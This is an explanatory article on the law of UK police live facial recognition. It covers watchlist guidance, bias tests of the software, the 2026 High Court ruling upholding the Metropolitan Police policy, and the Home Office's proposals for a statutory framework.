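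In *The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's response to the College of Policing*, Sampson called the search for potential witnesses "somewhat sinister". He argued that a witness is normally someone who has agreed to help, so the police already know who they are, and he questioned why the police would otherwise have a picture of them. The guidance gives the example of a knife attack where the only CCTV footage shows the faces of bystanders but not the attackers, and the police put the bystanders on a watchlist. This explains where the picture comes from, but does not address Sampson's concern for people who may have chosen not to come forward. The College had based this category partly on "Facing the Camera", so Sampson was objecting to an idea that his predecessor had accepted.

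However, this category has the strictest conditions. The police may use it only exceptionally, and must explain in writing why they need to find the person and why less intrusive methods would not work. The categories of suspects and people who pose a risk of harm are probably more important in practice. The guidance sets no minimum seriousness for the suspected offence. "Harm" includes financial harm and risks to a person's own welfare, so someone can be on a watchlist without being suspected of any crime.

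These categories are still narrower than the one the Court of Appeal rejected, because the police need a reason beyond their own interest in a person. But under the guidance, forces should limit watchlists to the categories in their own policies, "such as" those it suggests, so a force may write different ones. The judges were mainly concerned about the discretion left to the individual officer who compiles a list. The guidance reduces that discretion, but gives considerable discretion to the force and the senior officer who authorises the deployment.

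The draft allowed police to use the cameras only at locations where they had reasonable grounds to suspect that at least one person on the watchlist would be present. 5 Essex summarised the criteria in the final version as targeted, intelligence-led, and limited in time and area. Officers must consider how much privacy people expect at places such as hospitals, schools and places of worship. Signs should warn people early enough for them to avoid the cameras. Whitelaw thought the guidance filled the gaps identified in Bridges, but expected further legal challenges over the broader watchlist categories.

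Sampson thought Parliament needed to debate how often the police could stop people and make them prove their identity. He said that the guidance focused on data protection, but that surveillance could also discourage people from travelling, meeting or speaking freely.

### Testing the software for bias

The Court of Appeal had told the police to find out for themselves whether their software was biased. In the Lords debate, Williams said that South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police had found no evidence of bias. She also cited a US government test of an NEC algorithm, in which the difference in false matches between groups was "undetectable". The two forces used a different algorithm with the same technology and training data.

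The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, published an independent test of the forces' NEC software in spring 2023. About 400 volunteers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities walked past police cameras among ordinary passers-by. The laboratory put the volunteers' pictures on watchlists and measured how often the software recognised them and how often it produced false alerts.

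At a threshold of 0.6, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers who passed the cameras. It produced a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 images, and for about one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. A longer list produces more false alerts because the software compares each face with more people. Both rates are well below the ceiling of one in 1,000 that South Wales Police had set during its trial.

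The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between men and women or between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.6 or higher. At lower thresholds, the software produced disproportionately many false alerts for Black people. The results support police use of the software only at the higher thresholds, but the revised code does not set a minimum. They also do not prove that the software is unbiased at 0.6, because false alerts were so rare at that setting that the test could have missed a real difference between groups.

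In December 2025, the Home Office published another test by the laboratory, which found much larger differences in the software that police forces use to search the Police National Database. At one setting, searches produced false matches for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. For Black women, the figure was 9.9%. This software is a different product and searches for matches to recorded images, so the findings do not apply directly to live facial recognition. But they show why the police can infer little about one system from a good result for another.

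### The attempt to abolish the office

When ministers revised the code, they were already reviewing data protection law more widely. The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, introduced in 2022 and again in 2023, would have abolished the commissioner's office and the code. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner would have taken over the work on DNA and fingerprints, but not the surveillance camera work. Peers discussed the abolition at the bill's second reading in December 2023, according to Connected by Data's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*. The bill fell in May 2024 because Parliament had not passed it before the general election.

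Sampson had left in October 2023, and the following month became a non-executive director of Facewatch, a company that runs facial recognition systems. Tony Eastaugh took over in December and served until August 2024. The post then stayed vacant for almost a year. In July 2025 Whitelaw became interim Biometrics Commissioner, but the surveillance camera role remained vacant.

The new Labour government introduced its own data bill, which omitted the plan to abolish the office. The bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025 and left the code and the commissioner's existing functions in place. William Webster, a professor who studies surveillance and privacy, began a two-year term in the joint post on 1 November 2025.

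## The London ruling and the promised statute, 2024–2026

The revised code left each police force to decide whom it could put on a watchlist and where it could use the cameras. On 21 April 2026 the High Court ruled that the Metropolitan Police (the Met), which covers most of London, had answered both questions clearly enough. Lord Justice Holgate and Mrs Justice Farbey decided the case, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026). The government had already consulted on a statute for police facial recognition, and it published its proposals in November 2026.

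### The stop at London Bridge

On 23 February 2024, Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner who volunteers with young people in areas affected by youth violence, walked past police facial recognition cameras near London Bridge station. The software matched him with his brother, who was wanted on a court warrant for breaching bail and was accused of seriously injuring Thompson. Officers doubted they had the right man but questioned Thompson and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. The stop lasted more than 20 minutes, according to Big Brother Watch.

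Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, filed a claim that May. Dan Squires and Aidan Wills, who had represented Bridges, acted for them. Eleven days later the Met accepted that parts of its policy were unclear and asked to pause the case while it carried out a review. It published a new policy on 11 September 2024. The claimants challenged the new policy instead and dropped their claim over the old one, on terms that included a payment to Thompson. The court therefore did not rule on the policy in force when officers stopped him.

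The Surveillance Camera Commissioner took no part in the case. The Equality and Human Rights Commission was the only intervener and received permission in July 2025. The commissioner's surveillance camera role was vacant then, and Webster took office less than three months before the hearing in January 2026.

### The September 2024 policy

The policy allows the Met to use live facial recognition in four situations (paragraphs 92–117):

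- At a crime hotspot, or on a route into one within about 300 metres. The watchlist may include people whom the local police suspect of the types of offence common in that hotspot, people suspected of serious crime, people wanted by the courts, and people under certain court orders or public protection arrangements.
- At a missing-person hotspot, where the watchlist includes everyone the Met is seeking as missing.
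- At or near critical infrastructure, such as an airport, or a public event where intelligence suggests a threat to public safety. This watchlist may also include people with convictions for terrorism or explosives offences.
- At a place where specific intelligence suggests that someone eligible for a watchlist is likely to be. Here the Met may also look for vulnerable people and victims of serious crime.

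A crime hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command area. The Met divides London into a fixed grid of hexagons and scores each one on the number of crimes, their seriousness and how often they occur. Because the threshold is relative, every command area has hotspots, even if it has little crime.

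An officer must apply in writing for each deployment. The authorising officer must refuse if the deployment would be disproportionate or if a less intrusive method would work.

Big Brother Watch credits the lawsuit with removing broad watchlist categories for people at "risk of harm", victims, and associates of people on the list. Under the policy, the Met may still list vulnerable people and some victims if it has specific intelligence about where they are.

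### Why the Met won

The judges applied the Bridges test, which requires published rules to be clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. They agreed with the Court of Appeal about how intrusive live facial recognition is. The Equality and Human Rights Commission argued that the technology had become more intrusive since 2020, but the judges saw no evidence of a significant change (paragraph 206).

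In Bridges, the Court of Appeal had objected to individual officers having "too much discretion". Holgate and Farbey were less concerned about discretion itself. They held that even a broad discretion can be lawful if rules stop officers from using it arbitrarily (paragraphs 38 and 60).

The result differed mainly because the Met had written rules defining which categories of people it could list and which locations it could use. South Wales Police had allowed itself to list anyone of intelligence interest and had no criteria for locations. The judges called the Met's rules "a long way from Bridges" (paragraph 228). They also found it telling that Squires did not name any specific missing safeguard.

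Squires's main argument was that the policy did not connect the people on a watchlist with the place where police looked for them. The Met could, for example, search north-east London for someone who lived and offended in the south-west. The judges found a connection for local suspects and for people under court orders, because their alleged or proven offences had to be of a type common in the hotspot. The Met accepted that there was none for suspected serious criminals, people wanted by the courts or offenders under public protection arrangements. The judges thought this did not matter, because if police were already scanning a crowd for some people, adding other names made the scan no more intrusive for everyone else (paragraph 223).

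This overlooks false alerts. According to the National Physical Laboratory's figures in the judgment, these become more common as a watchlist grows. Thompson's brother was wanted by the courts, so under the new policy the Met could still put him on a watchlist for any crime hotspot in London, and Thompson could trigger an alert at each of them. But the extra risk to most people is very small and would probably not have changed the result.

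The claimants also objected that the Met could identify hotspots from its "operational experience" as well as from crime data and intelligence. They considered the phrase too subjective. The judges took it to mean the force's collective knowledge of London, which officers could use only to assess whether an area met the top-quarter threshold (paragraphs 194–200).

### How much of London the policy covers

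Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, estimated for the claimants that crime hotspots and their access routes covered 85% of the Met's area. When he counted only roads and paths, the figure was 62%. The Met replied that hotspots covered 25% of London, and that the areas within them where it could physically place cameras covered 7.6% of London.

The Met's 7.6% is a share of all of London, including rivers, gardens and private buildings where the police could not put a camera, while Utley's 62% appears to be a share of the roads. The two sides also seem to have read the definition of a hotspot differently. An area qualifies if it is in the top quarter for either its crime rate or its increase in crime, so up to half of all areas could qualify. The Met gave a figure of 25%, which suggests that it used a single ranking.

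The judges refused to admit Utley's reports because the size of the area a policy covers does not determine whether it is lawful (paragraph 177). This follows from their test, since a clear rule can still allow cameras almost everywhere. Whether the police should scan so many people is a question of proportionality, which the claimants had not raised.

Proportionality arose in the case only as a safeguard within the policy. Squires said the section on it merely restated the law. The judges replied that it gave officers practical guidance, such as on the greater privacy people expect near a clinic or school and the risk of deterring protesters. Under the policy, a deployment is also less likely to be proportionate if it affects more people. In Bridges, the Court of Appeal had declined to add up the effects on everyone scanned, so the Met's policy is stricter than the case law on this point.

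In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) considers that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. The claimants did not rely on the public sector equality duty, and the judges described their argument about racial discrimination as "faintly asserted". The judges also declined to consider the effects of permanent cameras. Their ruling covers only the Met's policy, so another force with vaguer rules could still lose in court.

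Thompson announced on the day of the judgment that he would appeal. There appears to be no public report yet on whether he has received permission. Carlo said in a Big Brother Watch statement the appeal was intended to reserve the cameras for the most serious cases. That may be difficult, because neither court in Bridges thought the law required such a limit.

### The growth in use

The Met carried out 130 deployments between 11 September 2024 and 10 May 2025 and scanned about 1.7 million faces, according to the Equality and Human Rights Commission's statistician (paragraph 167). That is about 13,000 faces per deployment, similar to the figure for South Wales. But the Met's watchlists contained an average of 15,537 people, compared with 400 to 800 in the South Wales trial. Big Brother Watch puts the Met's total for 2025 at 4.2 million faces, more than eight times as many as South Wales Police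 scanned in its whole trial.

False alerts have become much rarer. In South Wales, about 72% of alerts were false in the year after the first deployment. In London, 2.1% were false between January and 10 September 2024, with one false alert for every 33,435 faces. The Met raised its threshold from 0.6 to 0.64 in July 2024. After the new policy began, none of the 453 alerts in the rest of 2024 was false, and there were 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025 (paragraphs 138–139).

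From October 2025 to March 2026 the Met tried out static cameras in Croydon, south London, mounted on structures such as lampposts. It monitored them remotely, with officers nearby to stop people. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. Bridges's lawyers had calculated one arrest for every 13,600 faces in South Wales. The Met's much longer watchlists probably explain part of the difference.

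The Met reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21%. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) cited both figures in support of the technology. Cameras could reduce crime by deterring offenders or helping police arrest them, but the Home Office gave no figures for similar town centres over the same months, so crime might have fallen without the cameras. Other policing may have contributed, and some offenders may have moved elsewhere.

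In June 2026 the Met announced that it would install static cameras in Soho and the West End, the shopping and theatre district around Oxford Street, by the end of the year. Its commissioner, Mark Rowley, said that policing "will fail" if it cannot use technology to keep pace with criminals (Digital Journal, *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 2026). The government has also spent £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans in England and Wales.

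The police now also use the technology to check on people who may be obeying the law. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, officers used it to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their restrictions. Privacy International (2026) reports that in November the Met began a six-month trial in which 100 officers can use their phones to identify people. The High Court upheld a policy that covers a dedicated CCTV system but does not cover phones.

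### The consultation

From 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026 the Home Office sought the public's views through its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025). According to *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*, a summary by the technology trade body techUK, the main questions included whether the police should need a sufficiently serious reason to use facial recognition, who should authorise it, and when officers could search passport or immigration records. The Home Office also asked whether the law should cover other technologies, such as voice recognition and software that infers emotions.

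It proposed a new body to take over and expand the work of the commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

Liberty wanted Parliament to list the permitted purposes in the Act and to require independent authorisation, as the Information Commissioner had urged in Bridges. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, Liberty recommended a model based on the EU's AI Act, with the strongest justification required for the most intrusive uses.

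Webster similarly wanted the law to set out principles and purposes. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *BSCC Response to Home Office Consultation* offers a "light touch" blueprint and calls for a legal definition of biometrics that includes faces, voices and irises. He emphasised oversight powers to audit, inspect and enforce compliance. These mostly apply after the police have used the cameras, whereas independent authorisation could prevent a deployment.

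Big Brother Watch wanted tighter limits on police use of facial recognition. Its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) called the consultation "especially urgent" because the government planned more deployments. Carlo argued that the police should stop using the technology until the consultation ended. In June 2026, digital rights groups sent the Home Office a joint list of what they considered the minimum protections, as Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reported.

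The Home Office received 1,261 completed online responses and 588 by email, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). It did not treat these responses as representative of public opinion and also drew on a survey of 3,920 adults.

### The government's proposals

The government published its response, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), on 4 November. The government intends to give the police and other public bodies specific powers to use biometric technologies, with corresponding obligations. According to EconoTimes, the framework would cover law enforcement and some safeguarding work in England and Wales, and the government would introduce it through the Police Reform Bill.

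A single independent body would replace the existing oversight roles, monitor compliance and enforce standards. In extreme cases it could seek an injunction to stop a force from using the technology, whereas the commissioner can only advise.

The government would also write a new statutory code in consultation with this body. The Home Office says all forces "must abide by" it, a stronger requirement than the present duty to have regard to the Surveillance Camera Code. A separate code would cover businesses, including shops. The police could use only technology that had passed rigorous independent tests for bias by age, sex or race.

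To limit where the police could use facial recognition, the Home Office promised a law that would allow it only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". How much this would restrict the police depends on the final wording. With 15,000 people on a watchlist, officers could reasonably believe that at least one of them could be on almost any busy London street. The law would be much stricter if it required reasonable grounds to think that a particular person was likely to be there.

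The Home Office's announcement did not include independent authorisation of deployments or a minimum seriousness for the offences that could put someone on a watchlist.

### Webster's reply

Webster welcomed the plans on 17 November, in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He had seen police forces use live facial recognition in different ways and thought that national standards could make their practice more consistent. He also supported extending the rules beyond the police and wanted Parliament to be able to add new technologies later. However, he said the government had not explained:

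- which oversight arrangements would be in the Act and which in the code;
- how to measure necessity and proportionality;
- who would decide whether a particular use of the technology was effective and acceptable;
- what meaningful oversight would involve in practice;
- how national technical and operational standards would develop;
- how anyone would enforce the rules on businesses;
- whether the new body would have enough resources.

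The first of these could matter most for the limits on who can be put on a watchlist and where police can use facial recognition. If the government leaves those limits to the code, ministers may be able to change them without a new Act, as they did when they revised the Surveillance Camera Code in 2021.

The government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill when Webster replied. On 25 November the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, announced in its *New inquiry* (2026). The inquiry will examine the government's proposals to improve how police forces adopt new technologies, and whether those technologies are delivering the intended benefits.

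### The law in December 2026

A police force that uses live facial recognition must still follow the mix of general laws, codes and local policies that the courts considered in Bridges. The force's own policy is especially important because the other rules do not specify whom it may put on a watchlist or where it may use the cameras.

| Source of law or guidance | Present position | Proposed change |
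|---|---|---|
| Common law | Police may gather information to prevent and detect crime | Specific powers in an Act |
| Human Rights Act 1998 | Police need clear published rules and must act proportionately | None announced |
| Data Protection Act 2018 | Use must be strictly necessary, and forces must assess high risks in advance | None announced |
| Equality Act 2010 | Forces must take reasonable steps to find out about possible bias | An additional requirement for independent bias testing |
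| Surveillance Camera Code | Forces must have regard to it and should publish their watchlist categories and location criteria | A new statutory code that forces must follow |
| College of Policing guidance | Suggests watchlist categories and criteria for locations | None announced |
| The force's own policy | Sets the who and where rules | Would have to comply with the new Act and code |
| Oversight | The commissioner advises, and the Information Commissioner enforces data protection law | A single body in place of the existing biometrics and surveillance camera roles, with power to seek injunctions |
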